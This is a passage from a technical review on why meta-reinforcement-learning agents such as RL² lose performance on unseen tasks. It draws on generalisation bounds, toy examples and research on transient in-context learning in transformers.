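A second environment, Dark Key-to-Door, is a 9 by 9 gridworld in which the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Here the full-context transformer's validation return did fall noticeably, between about 35 and 40 million training steps in all three seeds, while Memo's stayed stable. This fits the definition of test-return decay if the validation layouts were new to the agent.

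Gupta and colleagues think the likely cause is training instability, which is common in agents with long contexts. They don't plot training return beside the validation curve, so training return could have dropped too. The environment has 6,480 ways to place a key and a door in different cells. If training sampled widely from them, memorising a small set of layouts would be unlikely to explain the drop.

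Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, tested related agents on 256 held-out tasks per benchmark. In an 8 by 8 version of Key-to-Door, Memo opened 29.6 doors in the first 500 steps of a 4,000-step run and 10.6 in the last 500. In a repeated maze, the full-context transformer's score fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues froze the weights before these tests, so here too the declines occur within a task. They tested only the final checkpoint, so their results don't show whether an earlier one would have scored better.

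In the table below, "not measured" means that the published results don't follow test performance over training.

| Environment and agent | Type of test | Gap seen | Decay seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah-velocity, LDM | Disjoint | Size not reported | Yes, faster with fewer generated tasks |
| Ant-direction, RL² | Disjoint | Size not reported | Training return falls; no test decay reported |
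| Ant-direction and Ant-goal, variBAD | Disjoint | Yes | None reported |
| Robots reaching targets, MAML and other baselines | Held-out | Little or none | None reported |
| Robots reaching targets, MAML and other baselines | Disjoint | Yes | None reported |
| ML10, MAML over 300 updates | Disjoint | 21.0% training, 13.2% test | Slight, size not reported |
| ML10 and ML45, MAML and RL² over ten seeds | Disjoint | Not shown | None reported |
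| ML1 pushing, ECET | Held-out | 100% training, over 80% test | None reported |
| ML10, ECET | Disjoint | Over 80% training, about 35% test | None reported |
| ML45, ECET | Disjoint | Over 60% training, about 40% test | None reported |
| ML45, MetaBFM | Disjoint | Yes, test success near zero | Not measured |
| Modified Coinrun and Heist, RL² | Held-out | Yes, until about 10,000 levels | Not measured |
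| Finding objects in homes, Memo | Held-out | Compared only within trials | None reported between two late checkpoints |
| Dark Key-to-Door, full-context transformer | Validation layouts | Not reported | Return falls, probably from unstable training |

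## Why does the best policy for the training tasks fail on new ones?

A policy can earn the highest possible average return on its training tasks and still do badly on new ones. Theory explains this generalisation gap fairly well, but it explains much less about why test return would rise before it falls.

### The true objective and the training objective

Write R(π, M) for the total reward that policy π earns on average in a trial on task M. The true objective is the average over the task distribution p:

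J(π) = the average of R(π, M) over tasks M drawn from p.

With N training tasks, M₁ to M_N, training instead tries to maximise

Ĵ(π) = [R(π, M₁) + R(π, M₂) + … + R(π, M_N)] / N.

In *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021) write Ĵ as a special case of J in which each training task has probability 1/N and every other task has probability 0. The policy that maximises Ĵ is therefore Bayes-optimal if the training tasks are the only possible tasks.

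A task that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent observes during a trial, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief in each task by the probability of the latest observation under that task. If an observation is impossible in every training task, all the products are 0 and the rule gives no new belief.

The agent's response to a history (the states, actions and rewards so far in the trial) affects the training objective Ĵ in proportion to the history's probability in the training tasks. If that probability is 0, every response gives the same Ĵ. Many policies can therefore tie for the highest Ĵ and still act very differently on a new task, where such histories can occur.

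### A game with six doors

An invented game shows how much return a policy can lose this way. A prize is behind one of six doors, and the agent opens one door at a time. Finding the prize ends the game and gives a reward of 10 minus the number of openings. Six openings without the prize also end the game and give a reward of −6. In training, the prize is behind door 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. In testing, it is behind door 4, 5 or 6.

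An agent that opens the doors in random order without repeats needs 3.5 openings on average, so it earns 6.5 in both training and testing. Training favours a specialist that opens doors 1 to 3 first, because it needs only 2 openings on average in training and earns 8. The specialist never makes a fourth opening in training, so its plan for one has no effect on its training score.

| What the agent does | Prize behind 1–3 (training) | Prize behind 4–6 (testing) | All six doors equally likely |
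|---|---|---|---|
| Opens doors in random order, no repeats | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Opens 1–3, then the remaining doors | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Opens 1–3, then picks any of the six at random each time | 8 | −1.3 | 3.3 |
| Opens 1–3, then opens them again | 8 | −6 | 1 |

The learned search order lowers test return by 1.5 points, from 6.5 to 5, because the specialist opens three empty doors before it finds the prize. Untrained behaviour after the third empty door can lower the return by another 11 points, from 5 to −6.

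The last column covers the case where the prize could be behind any of the six doors and the designer happened to sample only three of them. Every search order without repeats averages 6.5 over the six doors, so the choice of order makes no difference here. The agent that keeps reopening doors 1 to 3 still loses 5.5 points. A search order that was right for training can therefore partly explain a low score on a disjoint test, but not a low average over all six doors, which can only come from what the agent does after its search fails.

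A gridworld agent faces the same choice once it has searched all the training cells. Lee and Chung think an agent trained only on goals in those cells is unlikely to search the remaining cells efficiently.

### Unfamiliar experience and unfamiliar contexts

Suppose the door game has a second round, with the prize in the same place. An agent that found the prize behind door 5 should open that door first and earn 9. To do so, its context has to record where the prize is, and its policy has to use that record to choose door 5. The agent was trained on both steps only with doors 1 to 3.

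Lee and Chung give two main reasons why context-based agents generalise badly. The encoder may turn unfamiliar experience into a poor context, and the policy may respond badly even to an accurate context because it has never trained on one like it.

Measurements in the LDM paper suggest that an encoder can handle new tasks. The paper runs LDM on all 45 gridworld goals and makes a two-dimensional plot of the task model's summaries from the end of each trial. The summaries for test goals fell between those for the inner and outer bands of training goals, matching the layout of the grid. The same happened in Ant-goal, where summaries for goals at distances of 1.5 and 2, which were absent from training, fell between those for nearer and farther goals.

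However, this encoder belongs to LDM's separate task model, which learns by predicting rewards with much of its other input randomly hidden. RL² trains its encoder only to raise return, and that encoder may summarise new tasks less well. Lee and Chung don't report a test that gives an RL² policy accurate contexts for unseen goals, so we don't know which failure caused the decay in RL². They do blame PEARL's policy, which they consider unprepared for unseen contexts in Ant-direction and Half-cheetah-velocity even after it has gathered experience.

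### Agents that ignore the evidence

An agent can also fail because it never learned to use its experience of a task. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call this the memorisation problem in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*. It arises when one fixed model can solve all the training tasks, because the learner can then do well in training without using the data from each task.

In image classification, for example, a meta-learner gets a few labelled pictures from some new classes and then has to label more pictures from those classes. Designers usually shuffle the labels, so that "1" means a cat in one task and a boat in another, and the learner has to use the labelled pictures to determine what "1" means. Without the shuffling, it can memorise a label for every training class and ignore the labelled pictures, which leaves it with no basis for labelling a new class. Similarly, a robot-arm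 agent whose input includes the name of the task, such as "close drawer", could learn a response to each name and never learn to adapt from experience.

Yin and colleagues define complete memorisation as the case where the model ignores the task's data. Yin's 2020 summary of *Meta-Learning without Memorization* distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the model can handle new data points from a training task but not a new task. Testing on fresh data from the training tasks would therefore not reveal the problem. Yin and colleagues found it in both gradient-based methods, such as MAML, and context-based methods, though their experiments used supervised learning rather than RL.

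In the one-round form of the door game, an agent can earn the maximum training score of 8 by memorisation alone. It opens doors 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 in that order, whatever it finds behind them. The same agent would score below the maximum in the two-round form, because the best score there requires remembering where the prize was.

Complete memorisation can't explain why RL² lost test return in the gridworld, because RL² reached the best possible training return in the fourth episode. That requires identifying the correct goal among the 18, so RL² must have used evidence from earlier episodes. It may still have learned only to tell those 18 goals apart.

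Lee and Chung found a clearer case in their own task model. When they didn't randomly hide inputs, the part of the model that predicts rewards used only the cell the agent was entering and ignored the summary of the task. It therefore predicted no reward in any test cell, which is always correct in training, where those cells are always empty.

### How many training tasks are enough?

More training tasks should bring Ĵ closer to J. Tamar and colleagues work out how many are enough to guarantee low regret, the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy. They assume that the numbers of states, actions and possible costs are finite, and that the learner can practise on the N sampled tasks for as long as it likes. (They minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which makes no difference to the argument.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy for the training tasks satisfies

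regret ≤ C × T × √(2 ln(2K/δ) / N),

where C is the largest cost of a single step, T is the number of steps in the trial, and K is the number of policies that always respond to the same history with the same action.

If a policy is chosen in advance, its average return over N random tasks is probably close to its true average. But training picks the policy with the highest average out of K, and when K is huge, some bad policies will score well by luck. The square root measures how much luck could raise a policy's average on the training tasks.

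K is very large because a policy needs a response to every possible history. With 2 states, 2 actions and 2 possible costs, each step has 8 possible outcomes, so a 10-step trial has about 8¹⁰, or 1.07 billion, histories. With two possible actions for each history, K is about 2 to the power of 1.07 billion. The formula then gives no guarantee with fewer than about 1.5 billion training tasks, and it takes about 150 billion to guarantee that regret is below a tenth of its maximum.

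An upper bound like this can be far too pessimistic, so Tamar and colleagues also construct a problem in which the number of tasks required grows exponentially with T. Each task has its own binary number with T digits. During the trial the agent sees the digits one by one, with a small chance of error in each. At the end it chooses once between two actions, one with cost 0 and the other with cost 1. The right choice for each number is arbitrary, as if set in advance by a coin flip.

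For T = 10 there are 1,024 tasks. If the designer draws 1,024 training tasks at random, many will be repeats, and about 37% of the possible tasks will never appear. The best policy for the training tasks has the right answer for every number in the sample. For a missing number, it treats the digits as a misreading of some number in the sample and gives that number's answer, which is no better than a guess. Being wrong about half the time on 37% of the tasks gives it an average cost of about 0.18. A Bayes-optimal agent, which has the right answer for every number, has an average cost close to 0.

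This proves that 2^T training tasks are not always enough. But the agent in this example fails because it lacks information. The answers follow no pattern, so no learning method could work out the missing ones, even with a better training objective.

Tamar and colleagues give another example where a simple rule would work on every task. The agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, each with a fixed reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The simple rule is to try both and stick with the better one. But a policy could also try both, then pick the better action if the two rewards match a training task and the worse one if they don't. After the two trials, this policy earns an average of 2/3 per step in training but only 1/3 on new tasks, where choosing at random would earn 1/2.

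Adding more training tasks would not rule this policy out, since a new task almost never has exactly the same two rewards as an old one. An agent could do slightly better in training by trying only one action, because that action's exact reward is enough to identify the training task. Tamar and colleagues note that a similar argument applies to this one-action policy. Both policies are extreme cases, and there is no evidence that a neural network would learn either. But they show that a near-perfect training return guarantees nothing about new tasks unless something else limits which policies training can produce.

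One such limit is a penalty on the policy during training, and Tamar and colleagues prove a second bound for agents trained with this penalty. The bound depends on a constant D, which limits how much more likely any history can be in one task than in another. If a history can occur in one task but not in another, D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens in the door game, because an agent can find door 1 empty only in tasks where the prize is elsewhere. Tamar and colleagues write that if a test task can lead to states that are out of reach in training, "it is impossible to guarantee anything" about the policy there.

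Extra episodes can make the problem easier. If the binary-number task lasted several episodes, an agent could try one action at the end of the first, see whether it was penalized, and choose correctly from then on. It would make at most one mistake per trial, even on numbers it never saw in training. Tamar and colleagues see this as a reason to look for training methods that encourage efficient exploration.

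### Regret and errors in the task distribution

Rimon and colleagues approach the question from the other side. They first estimate the task distribution, then find the best policy for that estimate. If f is the true distribution and f̂ is the estimate, their Lemma 3 limits the regret of this policy:

regret ≤ 2 × C × T × ‖f − f̂‖₁.

The last factor is the absolute difference between the two distributions, summed over all tasks. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no tasks in common.

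To prove the bound, let π̂ be the best policy for the estimated distribution f̂ and π* the best for the true distribution f. Switching between f and f̂ changes any policy's average score by at most C × T × ‖f − f̂‖₁. Under f̂, π̂ scores at least as well as π*. Switching to f can put π* ahead by lowering the score of π̂, raising the score of π*, or both. Since each score changes by at most C × T × ‖f − f̂‖₁, π* can be ahead by at most twice that amount.

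The lemma also covers ordinary training on N tasks if f̂ gives each of them probability 1/N. In the door game with all six doors equally likely, f̂ gives doors 1 to 3 a probability of 1/3 each instead of 1/6, and gives the others 0. The six differences of 1/6 add up to 1. Payoffs range from −6 to 9, so 15 replaces C × T, and the limit on regret is 30. This limit guarantees nothing, because regret can never exceed 15. The actual regret is 0 for the specialist that goes on to the remaining doors and 5.5 for the one that reopens the first three. The same limit applies to both, because both are best for the training doors.

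The lemma has another weakness when tasks vary continuously, like goals on a semicircle. The estimate f̂ from a finite sample puts all its probability on the sampled goals, so ‖f − f̂‖₁ equals 2 however many goals are sampled. Rimon and colleagues therefore apply the lemma to a smoothed estimate, which spreads each training task's probability over similar tasks.

With smoothing, the number of training tasks needed depends mainly on d, the number of quantities that describe a task. If the true distribution is smooth enough, the limit on regret shrinks in proportion to (ln N / N)^(1/(2 + d)). For tasks that differ only in the angle of the goal, d is 1, and going from 10 to 1,000 training tasks makes the limit about three times smaller. For tasks with 10 states, 4 actions and 2 possible costs, where every probability can vary freely, d is 480, and the same increase lowers the limit by less than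 1%. The limit grows in proportion to T, whereas the first bound by Tamar and colleagues grows exponentially with T.

Rimon and colleagues also tested how the number of training tasks affects real agents. They trained variBAD on a fixed set of random goals on the semicircle and tested it on 50 new ones, with 15 runs for each training set size. With 40 training goals it was close to optimal on the new goals, but with 10 it failed to generalise. Because this is a held-out test, a shift in where goals tend to be can't explain the failure. The results fit the prediction that a one-dimensional family of tasks needs only a modest number of training tasks.

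### Uncertainty that training leaves behind

An agent trained on too few tasks is uncertain about how new tasks work, and the best policy for new tasks has to allow for that uncertainty. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. The robot can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map, which always shows where the otters are.

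In training, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so the best policy for the training zoos is to use the map. New maps look different, and the robot will misread some of them. If it reads, say, 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek, even though peeking is worse in every training zoo.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the problem that such an agent really faces as an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters, and "epistemic" means that what is hidden here is knowledge the agent lacks. It works as follows:

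1. Start with a probability for every possible version of the environment, and update these probabilities on the training data. In the zoo example, the versions differ in how maps correspond to enclosures.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one version at random according to the updated probabilities.
3. Let the agent act in that version until the episode ends, without telling it which version it is in.

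If the initial probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this POMDP equals its expected test return, so the best policy for the POMDP is also the best for new situations.

The policy with the highest average return across the possible versions of a task can look very different from the best one for any single version. Suppose there are two equally likely versions and three actions. "Stay" always gives a reward of 0. A second action gives 1 in the first version and −2 in the second, and the third does the opposite. Staying is not the best action in either version, but it is the best choice for an agent without memory because each of the other actions averages −0.5. An agent with memory can do better by trying one of the risky actions once and using the result to decide what to do next.

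Ghosh and colleagues also tested the idea on images of clothing. The agent had to guess which of ten types of item a picture showed. It lost 1 point for each wrong guess and had up to 20 guesses. They trained an agent with a standard RL algorithm on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, this agent either guessed correctly straight away or repeated the same wrong guess until it ran out of guesses. An agent that never repeated a wrong guess did equally well in training but better on new pictures. It could make at most 9 mistakes on a picture, compared with 20 for the agent that repeated itself.

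The agent in this real experiment behaved like the worst specialist in the door game, though it had no memory. An RL² agent has memory but gets no practice using it on tasks unlike those in training. The epistemic POMDP results come from ordinary RL, so applying them to meta-RL is an inference.

In the same paper, Ghosh and colleagues trained an ordinary agent with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on only 50 levels of a maze game. The agent's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started with.

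### When test tasks come from a different distribution

The bounds so far assume that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, which is not true of the gridworld and most of the other tests where researchers have looked for decay. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, covers shifted distributions ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution"). For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected gap between training and test return is at most

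[√(2D) + √(2I₁/n) + √(2I₂/n)] / (1 − γ),

where n is the number of training tasks and γ is the discount factor. The D here is different from the constant in the previous bound:

- **D** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are the same.
- **I₁** measures how much the parameters learned in meta-training depend on which training tasks the designer happened to draw.
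- **I₂** measures how much the adapted policies retain about their own tasks, added up over all n tasks.

More training tasks reduce the I₁ term. The I₂ term can remain even with unlimited tasks, because I₂ is a sum that grows with n. The D term doesn't depend on n, so sampling more tasks from the wrong distribution doesn't reduce it.

Even a mild shift can matter. Suppose 60% of goals are on the left in training and 40% in testing, with no other differences. D is then about 0.08. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10, and the D term alone allows a gap of about 4.

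Liu also splits D into separate contributions from starting states, transitions and rewards, which lets us trace a shift to its source. In the gridworld, for example, only the rewards change between training and testing. Earlier bounds treated the environment as a whole.

But D is infinite when the training distribution includes tasks that never occur in testing, as in every fully disjoint test, including the one where RL² decayed. The bound then places no limit on the gap. It is more informative when the distributions overlap but differ in their proportions.

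To avoid infinite values, Liu derives a separate bound for agents that train on a broad set of tasks and are tested on some of the same kinds of task. In this setting, adding training tasks to prevent overfitting may not help unless enough of them are relevant to the test. The bound doesn't cover test tasks unlike those in training.

### The policy reached and the path to it

All of these results concern the policy that training reaches, or compare policies with each other, so none of them predicts how test return changes during training. Tamar and colleagues point out that their results apply only to exact optimal solutions, which are unattainable even for medium-sized problems. An agent that stops short of the optimum might generalise better, as sometimes happens in supervised learning.

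Liu comes closest to describing the path, with a bound for a version of MAML that adds random noise to each update. The bound includes a term for every update, so the gap it allows can widen as training continues. But a looser bound doesn't mean that the gap itself grows, let alone that test return falls.

In the zookeeper example, the final policy alone doesn't determine whether test return decays. If the robot learned to peek first and to read maps later, its success in new zoos would rise to 95% and then fall to 80%, while its success in the training zoos kept improving. If it learned to read maps from the start, it would end up with the same policy, but its success in new zoos could climb steadily to 80% and stay there.

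## Why can test return rise first and fall later?

The training objective favours specialising in the training tasks throughout training, so it is puzzling that the RL² agent in the gridworld did well on unseen goals early and lost that ability later. The most developed explanation comes from research on sequence-prediction models, where researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in much more detail. According to this explanation, a model learns a general solution first because it is simpler, then replaces it with a specialised one that fits the training tasks better. It is less clear how far this applies to RL agents, whose behaviour determines the data they learn from.

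### The same pattern in sequence models

A transformer trained on many sequences can learn to work out the rule behind a new sequence from the items it has already seen, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it resembles what an RL² agent does within a trial. Unlike the agent, the transformer only predicts, so its outputs don't affect the sequences it sees next.

Chan and colleagues noticed in 2022 that in-context learning can disappear as training continues, and Singh and colleagues popularized the term "transient" for this in 2023. That year, Raventós and colleagues also reported a task-diversity threshold. Their transformers treated each new regression problem as one of the training problems when trained on only a few, but solved it properly when trained on more than a critical number.

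*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that the loss can be gradual. Its network learns to label examples. At first, the network relies on the example-label pairs in the current sequence. Later, it relies on pairs stored in its weights during training, combined with the labels in the sequence. The two strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted from the first to the second.

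### Two predictors in three settings

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a model would learn the general strategy at all, given that the specialised one nearly always does better in training. They trained transformers on sequences from a fixed set of tasks drawn from a wider distribution, then compared each transformer with two ideal predictors. Both predictors apply Bayes' rule to the sequence so far, but the memorising predictor assumes that only the training tasks exist, while the generalising predictor assumes the full distribution.

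In the simplest setting, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The transformer receives the colours of balls drawn one at a time, with each ball put back, and predicts the next colour. The memorising predictor infers which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalising predictor counts how often each colour has been drawn, starting each count at one.

Suppose the three training urns contain 20%, 50% and 80% red balls, and the rest are blue. A new urn contains 70% red balls, and 70 of the first 100 balls drawn are red. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of 71/102, or about 70%. The memorising predictor gives the 80% urn a probability of more than 99%, so it gives red a probability of about 80%. More draws will bring its probability for the 80% urn even closer to 100%.

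The second setting is linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of weights, and each output is the weighted sum of an input's numbers, plus noise. After seeing several inputs with their outputs, the transformer predicts the output for a new input. The memorising predictor averages the weight lists from training, giving more influence to those that better fit the examples. The generalising predictor uses ridge regression, which fits new weights to the examples while penalising large weights.

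The third setting is classification. The transformer receives noisy items labelled 0 or 1 and must then label an item that appeared earlier in the sequence. The memorising predictor uses the label from training, while the generalising predictor finds the matching item in the sequence and copies its label.

In all three settings, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close the transformer's predictions were to those of each ideal predictor. With a moderate number of training tasks, the transformer started closer to the generalising predictor and moved towards the memorising one as training continued. With more training tasks and the same amount of training, it stayed closer to the generalising predictor.

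### A growing advantage against a fixed penalty

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this by treating training as a process that weighs the evidence for each predictor. It has three ingredients:

1. **A preference for simplicity.** The complexity K of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so they compressed the code and data for each predictor with several standard tools and used the smallest result. The memorising predictor needs the details of every training task, so it is more complex.
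2. **Better predictions.** On sequences from the training tasks, the memorising predictor has a lower average loss (prediction error). The difference is ΔL.
3. **Diminishing returns.** A network learns less from each new sequence as training goes on. N training steps therefore provide only γN^(1−α) units of evidence, where γ is a constant and α is between 0 and 1.

Together these give the log-odds of the memorising predictor over the generalising one:

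η = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − C.

Here N counts training steps, not tasks. C is the complexity penalty, ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The exponent β sets how strongly the network avoids complexity.

The log-odds determine a share w = 1/(1 + e^(−η)), and the transformer's predictions should be a blend:

prediction = w × memorising prediction + (1 − w) × generalising prediction.

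Early in training N is small, so the penalty outweighs the evidence and w is close to 0. If ΔL is above zero, the evidence keeps growing while the penalty stays the same, so w eventually approaches 1.

This formula fits the transformers' behaviour very closely. For each of 72 combinations of setting, network width, sequence length and task size, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using saved versions of the network from 11 training runs. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions in regression (R² = 0.97) and matched 92% of their predictions in classification. With the urns, the average rank correlation was 0.97.

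The fit covers only sequences from the training tasks. Test return is measured on unseen tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work. The fit also leaves out the very start of training, when the transformer may do little more than predict an average. The formula therefore describes how a specialised solution replaces a general one, but not the initial improvement that produces the general one.

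Wider networks memorised more readily. The fitted β decreased exponentially with the width of their internal layers, which suggests that larger networks are less biased against complexity. If the same were true of RL², a larger agent would lose test return sooner. Lee and Chung's main gridworld experiment can't test this because it doesn't vary the network's size.

### When the fall comes

The crossover is the point where both predictors have equal weight, so η = 0. Setting the evidence equal to the penalty gives

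γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL = C,

and solving for N gives the crossover time:

N* = [C / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2. If the ratio of the penalty to the advantage, C/(γΔL), is 200, the crossover comes after 200² = 40,000 steps. If the ratio is 400, it comes after 160,000 steps, so doubling the ratio makes the general solution last four times as long.

The ratio alone doesn't determine how sudden the change is. Both of these invented cases have a ratio of 200:

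| Training steps | Memorising share, C = 20 and γΔL = 0.1 | Memorising share, C = 4 and γΔL = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Under 0.01% | 12% |
| 30,000 | 6% | 37% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 91% | 62% |
| 90,000 | Over 99.99% | 88% |

A researcher who tested the network at 30,000 and 50,000 steps would see an abrupt loss of generalisation in the first case and a modest decline in the second.

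Adding training tasks delays the crossover in two ways. The memorising predictor has more tasks to store, so C grows. The training tasks also cover the full distribution more densely, so the two predictors make more similar predictions and ΔL shrinks. If new tasks doubled C and halved γΔL, their ratio would rise from 200 to 800 and the crossover would move from 40,000 to 640,000 steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues checked this with the urns. The crossover time grew more than proportionally with the number of training urns, as the formula predicts. The last two crossovers they observed departed from the predicted curve, as progress towards memorising slowed late in training. They attribute the slowdown to the learning-rate schedule.

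If the two predictors become almost identical, ΔL approaches zero and the crossover may never happen. This is another way to understand the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, contrary to the earlier claim by Raventós and colleagues that above the threshold, more training only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor. Similarly, a meta-RL agent whose test return holds steady until the end of a run might have lost return if training had continued.

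*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) gives further evidence that more tasks help. It varied the number of tasks from 24 to 192 while keeping the total number of training prompts at 1.2 million. More tasks narrowed the gap between performance on training and unseen tasks, even though each task appeared in fewer prompts.

The range of the tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports on 480 models trained on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. An angle, set between 15 and 180 degrees, controlled how different the tasks could be. Some models generalised to new tasks within the training range but failed outside it. Models trained on a narrow range did badly outside it even when trained on many tasks.

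The crossover formula is limited in what it can explain about the gridworld because it assumes that the training tasks are a sample of the full distribution, as in a held-out test. Lee and Chung used a disjoint test.

### The general solution as an unfinished one

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, propose a different explanation, in which the general solution is an early, incomplete version of the specialised one rather than a competitor to it.

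They studied the same regression problem with kernel regression, a method that makes predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. Its behaviour is easier to analyse than a transformer's. As the method gets more training data, it learns the specialised solution piece by piece, starting with the simplest mathematical terms:

1. It learns the average of the training tasks and predicts as if every task were that average.
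2. It learns to combine the inputs and outputs in the current sequence, which gives a good estimate of almost any task, including new ones.
3. It learns finer details of the training set, which pull its estimate towards the nearest training task.

In an example with 16 training tasks, error on those tasks fell throughout, while error on new tasks fell until the end of the second phase and then rose. Unlike the crossover formula, this account explains both the improvement and the decline. Turnbull and Simon also saw this pattern in a simple neural network with fixed internal features. Its error on new tasks dropped after about 100,000 to 1 million training sequences and started rising after about 10 million.

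The two accounts differ on why more tasks help. Turnbull and Simon argue that the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random sample looks more like the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution it came from. The network eventually memorises the details that distinguish the sample from that distribution.

To test this, they trained transformers on sets of 256 tasks that differed mainly in excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to a Gaussian's. A transformer trained on an ordinary random set generalised and then memorised. Reducing the set's excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorisation. When it was reduced to zero, the Gaussian value, the transformer kept generalising for the whole run.

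The task sets were all the same size, so size can't explain the delay. Turnbull and Simon also found that slight differences in the ideal memorising predictors' errors on new tasks didn't account for when memorising began. In a more extreme case, their simple network trained on only four carefully placed tasks, generalised almost perfectly, and still hadn't memorised them after a billion sequences.

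These results cover only linear regression with Gaussian data. If something similar holds in meta-RL, the spread of the training goals could matter as much as their number. The 18 gridworld goals lie in two separate bands, so they are a poor match for the full set of 45.

A network also appears to keep some of its general ability after it memorises. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes a small transformer that improved on held-out tasks and then overfitted. Projecting its trained weights onto selected directions closed about half the gap to its best early-stopping performance on those tasks. This fits Turnbull and Simon's account, in which memorising adds detail to a general solution. It also fits a blend of a general predictor and a memorising one, since reducing the memorising predictor's share would increase the general one's.

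### An exactly solved model

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, worked out the whole course of training for a much simpler network, a transformer reduced to one layer of linear attention. Linear attention omits the step that normally turns similarity scores into proportions. This makes the network's prediction a weighted sum of quantities computed from the prompt, so its training can be solved exactly.

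The solution separates the weights into independent directions. If the weights start at zero, direction i has the value

z_i(t) = (b_i / Λ_i) × (1 − e^(−Λ_i t))

after training time t. Here b_i measures how strongly the training data push the weights in that direction, and Λ_i is the rate of learning. The rate is higher for directions in which the training data vary more. For example, at t = 5 a direction with a rate of 1 is 99% of the way to its final value, while one with a rate of 0.01 is only 5% of the way.

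Bai and Huang trained this network on either 10 or 100 regression prompts, each from a different task. Training loss fell quickly in both cases. Test loss fell steadily with 100 prompts but rose with 10, even though the network fitted those 10 almost perfectly.

The network has 110 trainable weights, but 10 prompts can determine at most 10 independent directions in weight space, far too few to identify a rule that works for new tasks. Adding prompts lowered the final test loss, and problems with more inputs needed more prompts to reach the same loss.

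The run with 10 prompts overfitted without the early improvement seen in RL². Bai and Huang write that training made generalisation worse, and they report no initial fall in test loss. Turnbull and Simon give a reason to expect this: networks with linear attention can't represent the memorising predictor, so they can't move to it from the generalising predictor.

The solved model therefore shows how the number of tasks can determine whether further training helps or harms, even when training loss looks much the same. It doesn't explain why test return would rise first. It also uses each task in only one prompt, whereas a meta-RL agent trains on each task many times.

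### From predictors to policies

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the trade-off between performance and complexity to RL in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which depends on how much the weights around a solution can vary without making the policy noticeably worse. A simpler policy allows more variation and has a lower coefficient.

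In their theory, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers a simple policy with higher regret until it has seen n* episodes, and a complex policy with lower regret after that:

n* / ln n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

They then trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese on a grid with 11 by 11 open cells. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. Training went through distinct stages:

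| Stage | What the agent does | Average complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 training runs. Regret fell sharply at each change of stage, as the theory predicts. If the policies in stages 2 and 3 differed in regret by 0.1, the ideal learner would switch after roughly 20,000 episodes, according to the formula. Elliott and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how this ideal learner relates to ordinary training by gradient descent.

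The experiment supports the idea that simple policies come first in RL, but the simplest policy, which ignored the cheese, was also the least general. The agent became more general as its policy became more complex. A general behaviour will therefore come first only if it is also the simpler one. The experiment wasn't meta-RL, because the agent could see the whole grid and had no memory, and the agent wasn't tested on unseen tasks.

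In Lee and Chung's gridworld, that is plausible for part of the agent's behaviour. "Go back to where the reward was" is a short rule that works for any goal, while a policy that stores a separate response for each of 18 goals would be more complex. This comparison is an inference, since nobody appears to have measured the complexity of an RL² policy during training.

Even if RL² learned the general rule first, the loss-complexity account doesn't fully explain why it would abandon that rule. LDM matched RL²'s training return in the fourth episode, so a general rule for returning to a goal need not lower training return in that episode. The training advantage of specialising comes from the search at the start of a trial.

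### When the policy chooses its own data

An RL agent's experience changes as its policy changes, which suggests another explanation for the rise and fall. Early in training, the agent's moves are fairly random, so it may wander into test cells. These visits earn nothing in training, but they can reveal the goal in a test. As the agent learns an efficient route through the training cells, it stops visiting the test cells.

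Wandering alone can't explain a high return in the fourth episode, because the agent must also go back to the goal and stay there. The explanation works only if the agent learns to return to a reward before it stops wandering.

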